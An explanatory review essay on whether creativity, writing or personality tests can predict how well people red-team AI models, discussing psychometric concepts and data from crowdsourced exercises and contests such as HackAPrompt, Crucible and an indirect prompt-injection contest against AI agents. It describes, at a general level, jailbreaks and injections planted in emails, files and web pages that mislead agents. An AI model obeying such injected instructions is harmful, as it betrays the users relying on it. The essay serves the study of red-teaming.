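# Can red-teaming skill be predicted from tests of creativity and writing?

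## What red-teaming skill is and what it means to predict it

Red-teaming is probing an AI model, or a product that runs on one, to find harmful or unintended behaviour so that the developer can fix it. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. The US military used red teams as early as the 1960s to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted the practice. AI companies now assign the work to hand-picked experts, paid crowdworkers, visitors at public events and other AI models.

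Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. A red-teamer chats with the bot in ordinary English until it promises a refund on a year-old coat. The red-teamer sends the conversation to the developer, who changes the bot and checks that it no longer makes the promise.

Definitions vary beyond this core. A 2023 White House executive order called AI red-teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no agreement on scope or on how to judge success. Inie, Stray and Derczynski, in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), built a definition from interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. It covers only manual work, the kind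 that matters for hiring, done without malice by people looking for a system's limits.

People differ in how well they red-team. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to red-team models from the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that some workers were particularly good at it and others were not. An employer would like to identify the good ones before hiring anyone, which first requires defining "good".

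### Four things that go by the name of skill

Red-teaming skill can mean succeeding often. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the red-teamer wanted. A person who gets the refund promise in 40 of 100 conversations has a rate of 40 percent.

Finding severe failures is different from finding many failures. A bot that discloses another customer's home address, even once in 100 conversations, has failed worse than one that promises a refund. Ganguli and colleagues had workers rate their own success in each conversation from 0 to 4, and used a separate model to score how harmful the bot's worst reply was. The two measures were correlated, but imperfectly. Judging severity can also take expertise. Some workers asked dangerous technical questions, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a useless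 one.

A red-teamer may also be good at finding novel failures, meaning kinds of failure that the developer and earlier testers had not recorded. A high success rate can be misleading here because testers can repeat similar attacks. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused one sentence and changed a word or two each time, which was a sensible way to earn more when they were paid $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The company's own staff, probing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the released data. A kind of failure is new to the developer only once, so the second person to obtain the refund promise has found another instance of a known problem.

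Finally, red-teaming includes documenting failures so that others can reproduce them. Chatbots often answer the same question differently, so a useful report gives the exact wording, the model version and how many repeated tries ended the same way. Feffer and colleagues include reproducibility in their list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. The organisers had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the paper's six cases.

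The same people may not excel at all four. A test might predict who will write clear reports but be poor at predicting who will find novel failures, so a claim that a test "predicts red-teaming skill" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of skill.

### What a correlation looks like among ten applicants

A predictor is a measure taken before the work, such as a test score, a trial task or a job history. The criterion is the measure of later performance that the predictor is meant to forecast. The correlation between them is the validity coefficient, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

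In an invented example, ten applicants, A to J, take two tests. The employer hires all ten, which real employers rarely do, and counts the novel failures each one finds in the first three months.

| Applicant | Novel failures found | Score on test X | Score on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| E | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| F | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| G | 4 | 6 | 1 |
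| H | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| I | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| J | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Because every column uses each number from 1 to 10 once, we can calculate a test's validity coefficient from the differences between each applicant's number of failures and test score. We square the differences, add them up, multiply the sum by 6, divide by 990 (which is 10 × 99) and subtract the result from 1. The squares add up to 82 for test X and 132 for test Y, so the validity coefficients are 0.50 and 0.20.

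With a coefficient of 0.50, the forecast is useful but often wrong. If the employer had hired only the three highest scorers on test X (F, D and B), those hires would have found an average of 7.0 failures each. The top three on test Y (D, H and B) would have averaged 6.3. Three people drawn at random would average 5.5, and the three best finders average 9. A, the best finder, is not in the top three on either test. Among the 45 possible pairs of applicants, the person with the higher score found more failures in 30 pairs for test X and 26 for test Y. Guessing by coin toss would be right for about 22 or 23 pairs.

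An example with ten people can show what a coefficient means, but that sample is far too small to estimate one. If the data were real, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.50 would run from about -0.19 to 0.86.

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another judge does the scoring. If two judges disagree about which of F's findings are novel, the count for F is partly noise. Noise in either the test or the count pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Researchers can correct for this when they know how large the noise is.

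Range restriction also lowers correlations. It occurs when the people in a study differ less on the predictor than the applicants did. Suppose the employer had hired only the top five scorers on test X (F, D, B, A and G). Among those five, the correlation between score and failures found is -0.06, so a researcher who studied only them would conclude that a fairly good test was worthless. The same problem could arise in a study of professional red-teamers if their employers had already selected them for the trait being tested. Researchers can correct for range restriction statistically, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that hiring researchers had routinely overcorrected for decades and so overstated how well many selection methods work.

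The last of these concepts is incremental validity, which is how much a predictor improves the forecast when other predictors are already in use. Test Y looks weak on its own, but in this group its scores are almost uncorrelated with those on test X, and the best weighted combination of the two correlates with failures found at 0.58. If test Y's scores had just been a noisier version of test X's scores, they would have added nothing. For an employer who already runs a trial task, a creativity test may therefore add far less than its own coefficient suggests.

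### Signs and samples

Psychologists who study hiring divide predictors into signs and samples, a distinction that Sackett and colleagues credit to Wernimont and Campbell in 1968. A sign is a test of a trait that someone judges relevant to the job, such as reasoning ability, conscientiousness or attention to detail. A sample is a piece of the job itself, such as a typing test for a typist. A sign works only if the trait matters for the job and the test measures the trait, whereas a sample mostly has to resemble the work. On average, samples have predicted job performance better.

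A divergent thinking test, which asks for many different or unusual answers to an open question, is a sign. The argument for giving one to red-teamers is that, by analogy, people who can think of many uses for a brick may also think of many ways for a chatbot to go wrong. Personality questionnaires and tests of general mental ability (what tests of reasoning, verbal and numerical ability have in common) are also signs.

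Writing tests are harder to classify as signs or samples. Red-teamers work largely in prose, so any writing test somewhat resembles the job, but an essay on a set topic is still mostly a sign. Asking applicants to write up a failure so that a stranger can reproduce it comes much closer to a sample, though only of the documenting part of the job. Professional background also includes both. A degree or job title, the kind of thing employers list in job advertisements, is a sign of knowledge, while a record of failures that a person has already found and reported is a sample of past work.

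A trial task in which applicants probe a test chatbot for an afternoon is the clearest sample of the job, though it covers only part of it. The employer already knows the bot's weaknesses, so the task will show who succeeds often but give little evidence of who would find something new over three months. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples do not suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skill after hiring, and many capable applicants may never have red-teamed anything.

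### The direct evidence

The obvious way to find out whether tests predict red-teaming skill is to test people, have them red-team an AI model, and correlate their test scores with what they find. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a creativity test, a writing test or a personality questionnaire.

The nearest work is *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 33 security professionals who spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. They first took a short test of reflective thinking, in which the tempting answers are wrong, along with a questionnaire on risk-taking and two measures of how well a person's judgement resists positive or negative wording. Their scores were associated with the techniques they chose. For each standard deviation higher they scored on the reflection test, attackers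 moved from machine to machine 2.3 times as often, relative to how often they scanned the network for information.

These figures describe style, since Kim and colleagues did not test whether high scorers got further into the network. The technique counts also varied 3.64 times as much as expected under the model. Such extra variation normally makes results look more certain than they are, though Kim and colleagues took it to make their individual tests more cautious. After a rough standard adjustment, none of the twelve specific associations they report would pass the usual 5 percent threshold, but the overall patterns for reflection and for one of the wording measures would.

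Other work from the same project relates more directly to skill. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis by Oh and colleagues that found a statistical link between these scales and measured attack skill. In work listed on the USC Institute for Creative Technologies website, researchers also concluded that certain psychological traits may be "auxiliary indicators of cybersecurity skill". They called their findings preliminary and wanted broader samples that included professional red-teamers. The data also include a 15-item personality inventory, according to IARPA (2025), the US intelligence research agency behind the project. None of the measures in these studies is a test of creativity or writing, and none of the attacks targeted an AI model.

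The studies of attacks on AI models lack test scores. Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of every attempt, but they collected the data anonymously, so they could not relate even their workers' demographic details to their results. Inie and colleagues gave their interviewees no tests. They describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people tried to get language models to break their rules, and those who rated their own knowledge of the task higher tended to succeed more. A self-rating is a kind of predictor, but it is a poor substitute for a test because people may base it on their past success.

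In *Hacc-Man*, Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) propose using red-teaming to test creativity, rather than the reverse. They built an arcade game in which players try to outwit chatbots, for instance by persuading a car dealership's bot to give away a car. They argue that winning takes both producing many ideas and judging which are good, so the game could supplement existing creativity tests. That may be right, but it assumes a link between creativity and success at the game that still needs to be shown. Players give their age, gender and experience with language models, but no creativity score to compare with their results.

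*PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports a study of 11 people who red-teamed with a tool that rewrites their prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person. Participants who made more edits to the rewritten prompts tended to be more successful, with a correlation of 0.79. Because this editing happens during the work, it can't be used to predict success beforehand unless a trial task first shows who is inclined to edit.

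There is little sign of such a study in the wider literature. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and sorted them along thirteen dimensions. The only dimension that describes what participants bring to the task is their expertise, which ranges from no stated requirement to licensed professionals. The review focused on instructions, so the absence of test scores from its dimensions is only weak evidence that no such study exists. The design is practical enough that Orwig, Bellaiche and colleagues (2026) used a similar one in *Using AI to Generate Visual Art*, where they gave people two divergent thinking tasks to learn whether the scores would predict the quality of the art they made with AI.

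Until someone does the same for red-teaming, the case has to rest on indirect evidence, and each kind has a gap. Records of crowdsourced exercises and competitions can show how much red-teamers differ and whether the same people keep succeeding, but the participants usually took no test beforehand. Comparisons between professions use a crude predictor and often include few people. Research on creativity and writing tests uses good predictors but compares them with other outcomes, such as inventions or school grades. Hiring research has the most validity coefficients, though mostly for jobs that are nothing like red-teaming. Studies of people who look for faults in software or documents are closer to red-teaming. Experiments with AI systems as red-teamers can vary one ability at a time, but they don't test people.

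## Records of crowdsourced exercises and competitions

A test can predict who will red-team well only if some people reliably do it better than others. The logs of large exercises are a good place to look for such differences because they cover thousands of attempts by hundreds of people. Participants' results are very unequal, but much of the inequality comes from how long each person kept trying. It is still unclear whether the people who did well would do so again.

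### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues produced the most detailed analysis of individual red-teamers, which is also one of the oldest. They collected 38,961 attempts from 324 US crowdworkers between November 2021 and June 2022. The targets were twelve models, ranging from small ones with no safety training to large ones that refused most harmful requests. The researchers assigned models at random and did not tell workers which one they had, so nobody could improve their results by choosing weak models. All twelve models are now obsolete, but the method still applies.

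Workers chose how many conversations to have. About 50 of them produced about 80 percent of the attempts, or roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. A simple count of successful attacks would have ranked people mostly by how long they had worked, so the researchers had to adjust for the number of attempts to find out who was effective.

### How a mixed model separates effectiveness from volume

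Ganguli and colleagues used a linear mixed model, a kind of regression that gives each worker a personal adjustment, called an intercept. In simplified form, the result of a conversation is the sum of three parts:

result = expected result in those circumstances + worker's intercept + chance

The calculation has three steps, although the software carries them out together. It first estimates how well an average worker would do in the same circumstances, which in this study were the size and type of the model, how harmful the worker's written plan sounded, and which of two crowdwork websites the worker came from. Next, it averages the gap between each worker's actual and expected results. Finally, it shrinks that average towards zero, and shrinks it more for workers with few attempts, because a few lucky conversations can make any worker look skilled.

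The shrinkage multiplies the average gap by n / (n + k). n is the worker's number of conversations, and k is the variance due to chance in a single conversation divided by the variance in effectiveness between workers. In the invented example below, k is 10 and workers rate their success from 0 to 4.

| Worker | Conversations | Average rating | Expected rating | Gap | Multiplier | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
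| P | 400 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.98 | +0.49 |
| Q | 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | +1.2 | 0.33 | +0.40 |
| R | 400 | 1.8 | 2.0 | -0.2 | 0.98 | -0.20 |

P and R had the same number of conversations, but P's intercept is positive and R's is negative, so having more conversations does not by itself raise the intercept. R's average rating is close to P's only because R faced easier models. Q has by far the largest gap, but it is based on five conversations, so Q's intercept is slightly lower than P's.

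This analysis is the basis for the finding that Anthropic's workers differed in effectiveness. It is better evidence than any count of successes because it compares results per attempt on models of known difficulty. But a worker's intercept doesn't measure talent alone. The model had no term for practice, and a worker with 600 conversations had far more practice than one with 30. The released data do not include the time of each conversation, which makes it hard for other researchers to separate early performance from later improvement. Some workers reused one sentence with small changes, so their hundreds of conversations amount to repeated trials of a single idea, and the model's estimates of their effectiveness will seem more precise than they are. The adjustment for how harmful the plan sounded may also remove some real skill, if good red-teamers are better at choosing what to attempt.

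The measure of success was also noisy. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 sampled conversations on the 0-to-4 scale the workers had used. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the worker who had held the conversation. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined in the instructions, which is probably one reason for the disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes much of this noise, but not the bias of a worker who always rates generously. The published chart of workers' effectiveness uses a separate model's harm scores instead, which avoids that bias.

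Anonymity prevented Ganguli and colleagues from linking demographic details to success, but other researchers have done so. *STAR* (2024) compared red-teamers whose attacks concerned their own demographic group with those whose attacks concerned another group. Group members got the model to break a rule in 41 percent of attempts and outsiders in 35 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). When only breaches of the targeted rule counted, outsiders succeeded slightly more often (29 percent against 26 percent).

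### How unequal competition results are

Competitions attract more people than most paid exercises, and many offer prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Entrants tried to mislead AI agents through the emails, files and web pages the agents read. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day event with eleven puzzles, run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 400 days of activity on Crucible, a website with 30 challenges that people could attempt at any time. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of HackAPrompt, an early contest held in 2023 against models that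 are now obsolete.

| Exercise | People | Attempts | Successes | How results were spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 | 38,961 | about 35%, by workers' own ratings | about 50 people made about 80% of attempts |
| HackAPrompt (Schulhoff and colleagues) | over 2,800 | over 600,000 | 7.7% in practice, 83.2% in official entries | practice attempts fully anonymous |
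| Crucible (Mulla and colleagues) | 1,674 | 214,271 | 4,214 | median 18 attempts, mean 128, maximum 37,698 |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box (Bozdemir and colleagues) | 217 active | 2,116 puzzle launches | 1,772 | 72 solved all 11 puzzles, median 10 |
| 2026 contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | top 50 people had about 88% of attempts and of successes |

In the 2026 contest, the top 50 people, 11 percent of the entrants, made about 88 percent of the attempts and about 88 percent of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the concentration of successes to "a small number of skilled participants". But if the same 50 people led on both measures, they succeeded in about 3.2 percent of their attempts, about the same rate as the other entrants overall, and stood out only for how many attempts they made. If the researchers ranked entrants separately on each measure,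 the two groups of 50 may include different people, and some individuals could have been much more effective than others. Individual success rates are needed to determine whether they were.

Equally skilled users can get very unequal results. On Crucible, 1.97 percent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt by every user had exactly that chance, a user with 18 attempts, the median, would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a user with 128 attempts, the mean, would have a 92 percent chance. This is only an illustration, because success rates on Crucible's real challenges ranged from 0.03 to 28 percent per attempt. But it does mean that we can learn little about ability from the fact that 41.1 percent of users never solved a challenge, since many of them may have left early.

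The HackerOne and Hack The Box event counted each puzzle once per team, so nobody could raise their score by repeating a success. But most of the puzzles were too easy to separate the strongest entrants, and 72 of the 217 active players finished with the same perfect score. Another 287 people registered but solved nothing, and some of them may never have started. A perfect score also doesn't show who could find novel failures, because the organisers had planned the weaknesses in advance. Some teams solved the last puzzle by a route the organisers had not intended. They earned the same credit as teams that used the intended route, although they might be the entrants of most interest to an employer looking for novel failures.

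### What the logs cannot separate

Apart from talent, the most obvious explanation for differences in results is time. In the HackerOne and Hack The Box event, the median time for active teams to solve their first puzzle was 13.6 hours from the official start, but about 19 minutes from when a team first opened a puzzle. Most of the delay therefore depended on when people were free to play. This matters less to an employer than to a researcher, since salaried red-teamers work similar hours. Persistence may still be worth hiring for. If people who do well enjoy the work and so do more of it, the amount they do is partly a result of their skill, and a comparison that fully adjusts for that amount will understate how much people differ.

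Success rates also depend on which model people chose to attack. In the 2026 contest, 0.5 percent of attempts worked against the most resistant model and 8.5 percent against the least resistant one. Two equally skilled entrants could therefore have had success rates that differed by a factor of 17. The organisers hid the models' names, but entrants could switch freely and would soon have noticed which models were easier to attack. A mixed model like the one for Anthropic's crowdworkers could correct for this if enough people attacked several models.

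Success rates can depend even more on what counts as an attempt. HackAPrompt had a practice area, where 7.7 percent of prompts succeeded, and an official entry form, where 83.2 percent did. Entrants mostly submitted prompts they had already tried, so a person could have a low rate in one dataset and a high rate in the other without any change in skill. Rules and instructions also differ between events. In a 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the same AI attacker made 22,500 attacks under 45 versions of the instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. People may react differently from an AI attacker, but the result is a good reason not to compare one person's success rate at one event with another person's at a different event.

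The effect of tools is particularly hard to separate from ability. On Crucible, people who used programs to send at least some of their attempts solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6 percent for people who typed everything by hand. Mulla and colleagues present this as an advantage of automation. But sessions that used programs averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8.0, so part of the advantage again comes from making more attempts. People who can write such programs may also be more skilled or more determined. The researchers inferred who used programs from the timing and content of messages, and they acknowledge that they probably misclassified some manual sessions. They also point out that people seldom automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes, so people use programs more often on difficult challenges.

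Entrants to HackAPrompt could form teams of up to four, and some built software for sharing prompts with teammates and testing them in bulk. So a high team score could reflect one excellent red-teamer, four average ones or a good programmer.

Ideas also spread between competitors. During HackAPrompt, one team found a new technique that led to a marked rise in leaderboard scores. The organisers held office hours in an online community of more than 20,000 members, where entrants could easily have exchanged ideas. In a log of successes, someone who learned a technique from others gets the same credit as the person who invented it.

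The 2026 contest provides some of the best evidence on who came up with which attacks. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups that were nearly identical in wording and worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each. Nine people contributed to the fifth, and they may have copied one another or used the same publicly known technique.

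These groups illustrate the difference between succeeding often and finding novel failures. The 63 attacks count as 63 successes but are closer to one discovery. But a single discovery that works in half of the scenarios is probably worth more to a developer than dozens of unrelated successes against one weak model. The study therefore suggests that a few people made unusually valuable discoveries. Because each person had only one group of attacks, it cannot show whether they were better than other entrants at finding failures or had one good idea at the right moment.

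All of these exercises relied on volunteers. Open recruitment widens the pool, but people still choose whether to take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), for example, describes a US government pilot that any resident could join, and 457 people enrolled. If most volunteers already suspect that they will be good at red-teaming, range restriction will make any predictor look weaker than it is. Contests that attract both security professionals and curious beginners could instead make predictors look stronger.

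### Whether the same people keep succeeding

Repeated success would be the best sign of a lasting skill, because neither luck nor a technique that developers have since blocked carries over from one event to the next. The correlation between people's results in two separate events measures how consistently they succeed, and it also limits how well a test of lasting skill can predict those results. If results in two equally reliable events correlate at 0.36, a test that measures only lasting skill can correlate with the results of either event at no more than 0.60, the square root of 0.36.

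The HackerOne and Hack The Box event allows a rough version of this check within a single contest. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 73 of the 124 teams with at least ten solved puzzles solved the final and hardest one, compared with 1 of the 46 other teams that tried it. This comparison is partly circular, because the final puzzle counts towards the ten. Their figures can also be used to compare teams on the other ten puzzles alone. Of the 123 teams that solved all ten, 72 (59 percent) also solved the final puzzle, compared with 2 (4 percent) of the 47 that missed at least one and still tried the final. The correlation between solving all ten and solving the final puzzle is about 0.49, assuming that the paper's separate counts of players and teams refer to the same entrants.

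Teams that did better on the easier puzzles also tended to do better on the hardest one, and not only because weaker teams gave up before reaching it. But each team kept the same members, the same tools and roughly the same free time throughout the ten days. Any of these could produce a correlation of this size even if individual talent differed little. The result offers some support for trial tasks, since it suggests that performance on easy problems helps predict performance on harder ones. We cannot tell from it whether the same teams would win a different contest a year later.

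Success against several models doesn't necessarily show stable skill, because a person with one good attack could do well against all of them. In the 2026 contest, the researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on the most resistant model and tried them on the others, where between 44 and 81 percent succeeded, depending on the model. A fair test of stability would require people to find new attacks for each model, or would count near-identical attacks only once. It would also need many attempts per person, because some successful attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model.

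Researchers could run this kind of test with existing data. Anthropic's public data include an anonymous number for each worker and the size and type of the model in each conversation. Researchers could remove the near-duplicates, estimate each worker's effectiveness separately on two types of model, and correlate the two sets of estimates. Ganguli and colleagues do not report this calculation. A high correlation would show that effectiveness carried over from one type of model to the other within the same task, over at most seven months.

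The 2026 contest ran on Gray Swan Arena, a website that had already hosted a larger one in March and April 2025, with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the earlier contest, and both papers concentrate on which models failed and which attacks worked. If enough people entered both contests under the same account, the company that runs the site could check whether success in the first predicted success in the second, after adjusting for the number of attempts and the choice of models. Public leaderboards might already show some names recurring, although a name could also recur because that person enters every contest and spends more hours on it than anyone else.

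## How reliably red-teaming performance can be scored

A test can predict only the part of a red-teamer's score that would stay the same if the person did the work again. If scores were completely random, no test could predict them, however well it measured talent. Real scores are partly random, and how much depends on what the employer counts, who judges it and how much work each person does.

### How noise lowers a correlation

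Psychologists calculate the effect of noise with the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(predictor reliability × criterion reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences. A reliability of 0.80 means that 20 percent of the variance is error, as Hallgren (2012) explains in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*. The true correlation between two measures is the one we would see if neither contained error.

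Suppose a creativity test has a true correlation of 0.30 with the number of failures people find. If the test is perfectly reliable but the count of failures has a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation is about 0.21, which is 0.30 times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (1 × 0.50). If the test's reliability is 0.80, the observed correlation drops to about 0.19. If the count is pure noise, the correlation is zero for any test.

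Noise also means that researchers need larger studies. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) reports that a study needs 84 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. It would need about 170 to detect 0.21. When both measures have a reliability of 0.60, which many researchers would call good, a correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18 and the study needs 239 people.

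A reliability of 0.50 is realistic for many jobs. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' overall ratings of the same worker, and *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability* found 0.65. There appears to be no comparable figure for red-teamers.

More work per person raises reliability. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the usual formula, in which k is how many times longer the measurement becomes:

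new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the amount of work would raise a reliability of 0.50 to 0.67, and quadrupling it would raise it to 0.80. At a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation in the example would be 0.27 instead of 0.21. But the formula holds only if the extra work provides new evidence, and near-identical attacks do not.

Reliability also depends on how much people differ. Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. Experimenters like these tasks because they produce much the same effect in nearly everyone, but that also makes them poor at ranking individuals. Their average reliability was about 0.45. Red-teaming exercises have a similar conflict. A developer measuring a model wants the same result whoever takes part, while a researcher comparing red-teamers needs their results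 to differ. The researcher therefore can't use a chatbot that everyone can break or that nobody can.

### Why agreement between judges is not reliability

It is tempting to take an agreement statistic such as Fleiss's kappa, which was between 0.32 and 0.55 for Anthropic's conversations, and put it into the attenuation formula. Kappa measures something else, as its formula shows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

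In an example from Hallgren, two judges agree on 79 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.58. This kappa measures agreement on single cases, but the attenuation formula requires the reliability of each red-teamer's final score, which usually combines many conversations.

The invented figures below show how far apart the two can be. The example assumes that the red-teamers' true success rates average 35 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The judge who marks the conversations is either perfect or gets one in five wrong at random. Two of these error-prone judges would have a kappa of 0.34.

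| Conversations per person | Reliability with a perfect judge | Reliability with the error-prone judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Kappa is the same throughout the last column, while reliability rises from 0.13 to 0.90. Even with perfect judging, a score based on ten conversations can be unreliable because it depends too much on chance. Kappa also tends to be misleadingly low when one verdict is much more common than the other, as when nearly all attacks fail.

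The example assumes that judges make random mistakes. But some judges are consistently generous or strict, and *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) argues that this is not random error. On that view, correlations between raters, including the 0.52 and 0.65 above, can overestimate or underestimate reliability. According to the rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones called the proposal radical and defended the traditional approach. This matters for red-teaming because many workers rate their own success. A worker who always rates generously gets a very reliable score, but a test that predicts that score may be predicting generosity rather than skill.

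### What each score rewards

Employers and researchers have used or could use at least five kinds of score to measure red-teaming performance, and red-teamers can raise any of them without becoming more useful.

| Score | What it rewards | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Succeeding often | Repeat one working attack with small changes, or pick weak models |
| Severity rating | Serious failures | Seek replies that look alarming but contain nothing usable |
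| Count of distinct failures | Range | Report one failure as several |
| Novelty against a list of known failures | Finding what others missed | Reword a known failure, or report trivial oddities |
| Prize money or rank | Whatever the contest rules favour, often speed | Rush, or share ideas with other entrants |

The attack success rate, which seems the most objective measure, depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per task. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise with 127 paid red-teamers in the United States. Against one model, they succeeded in 36.2 percent of tasks but only 1.5 percent of attempts, because they made about 33 attempts per task. Scoring per task therefore favours red-teamers who keep trying.

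Scoring red-teamers by their success rate per attempt penalises exploration. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt and per scenario for an automated attacker that deliberately tries many unproductive approaches. In several areas its attempts rarely worked, but it found at least one attack that worked in most scenarios. A human red-teamer who worked this way would have a low success rate per attempt but might be the most valuable person on the team.

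Contest rank also depends on factors other than skill. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the first team to solve a level received full points and each later team received 5 percent less than the one before, down to a minimum of 75 percent, which rewarded speed. *SoK* (2026) analyses a US government contest in which automated systems searched software for faults. The winner scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up, and most of the gap between teams came from how well their systems kept running without crashing. Free time and better tools similarly affect rank in human contests.

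Organisers can block some kinds of gaming. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that in the same software contest, false submissions lowered a team's score, as did submitting several repairs for the same fault. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an exercise in which 40 red-teamers had to produce 20 successful attacks for each of five versions of a model's settings. Reviewers checked that the successes were varied and severe, so near-copies would have gained the red-teamers little. The researchers also counted how many attempts each success took, but because they were measuring the model, they reported averages, not individual results.

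### Who decides what counts as a success

Many researchers let software decide whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the attacks.

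Wan and colleagues then applied eight automated judges to identical replies from two older models. For one type of attack, they also had a person label all 1,040 replies. The person counted 4.2 percent of the first model's replies and 5.0 percent of the second's as successes, while the automated judges counted between 1.9 and 7.7 percent. Agreement with the person, measured by a two-judge version of kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. One judge rated replies on a 1-to-5 scale, and its success rate fell from 4.6 to 1.3 percent when the researchers counted only 5s as successes instead of ratings of 3 or higher.

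Although these percentages are small, the judges split on 112 replies, including 39 of the 48 that the person had labelled as successes. They all rejected the same 918 others. If red-teamers had produced these replies, most of the credit would have depended on which judge was used. The human labels are also imperfect, since they come from one annotator, who could check whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Severity ratings will have the same problem wherever red-teamers know more than their graders.

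The choice of judge can move a type of attack from first place to last. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight types of attack on three models. One type had the highest success rate, 96.0 percent, when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest, 2.7 percent, when another model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In a sample of 50 replies to this type of attack from one model, 31 only repeated the request in English.

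Two judges with the same overall accuracy can also favour different people. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the measured success rate is, on average:

share of real successes the judge accepts × true rate + share of failures the judge accepts × (1 − true rate)

A judge can give two equally skilled red-teamers different scores if they work in different styles. In a hypothetical case, both succeed in half their conversations, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each person's conversations. For the first, the judge accepts 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. For the second, the judge accepts 76 percent of successes and 16 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 46 percent. Scoring more conversations won't remove this gap, because the judge's error rates for each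 style stay the same. A writing test could appear to predict skill when it only predicts who uses the style the judge prefers.

### How instructions change the results

Even with a fixed judge, success rates depend on what the organisers tell people to do. Feffer and colleagues sorted 228 exercises and methods along thirteen dimensions. Some had a single line of instructions and others several hundred words. Some gave participants thirty minutes and others two weeks. They also differed in whether they defined harm, offered examples, prohibited certain actions or promised prizes.

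They tested some of these differences in an experiment with an AI attacker and no human participants. The researchers took five sets of instructions that real organisations had written for human red-teamers and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For each of the 45 versions, the attacker wrote 100 attacks and directed them at five target models. Another model judged the replies. Of the 22,500 results, 20,812 were usable.

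| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm: broad, intermediate, specific | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
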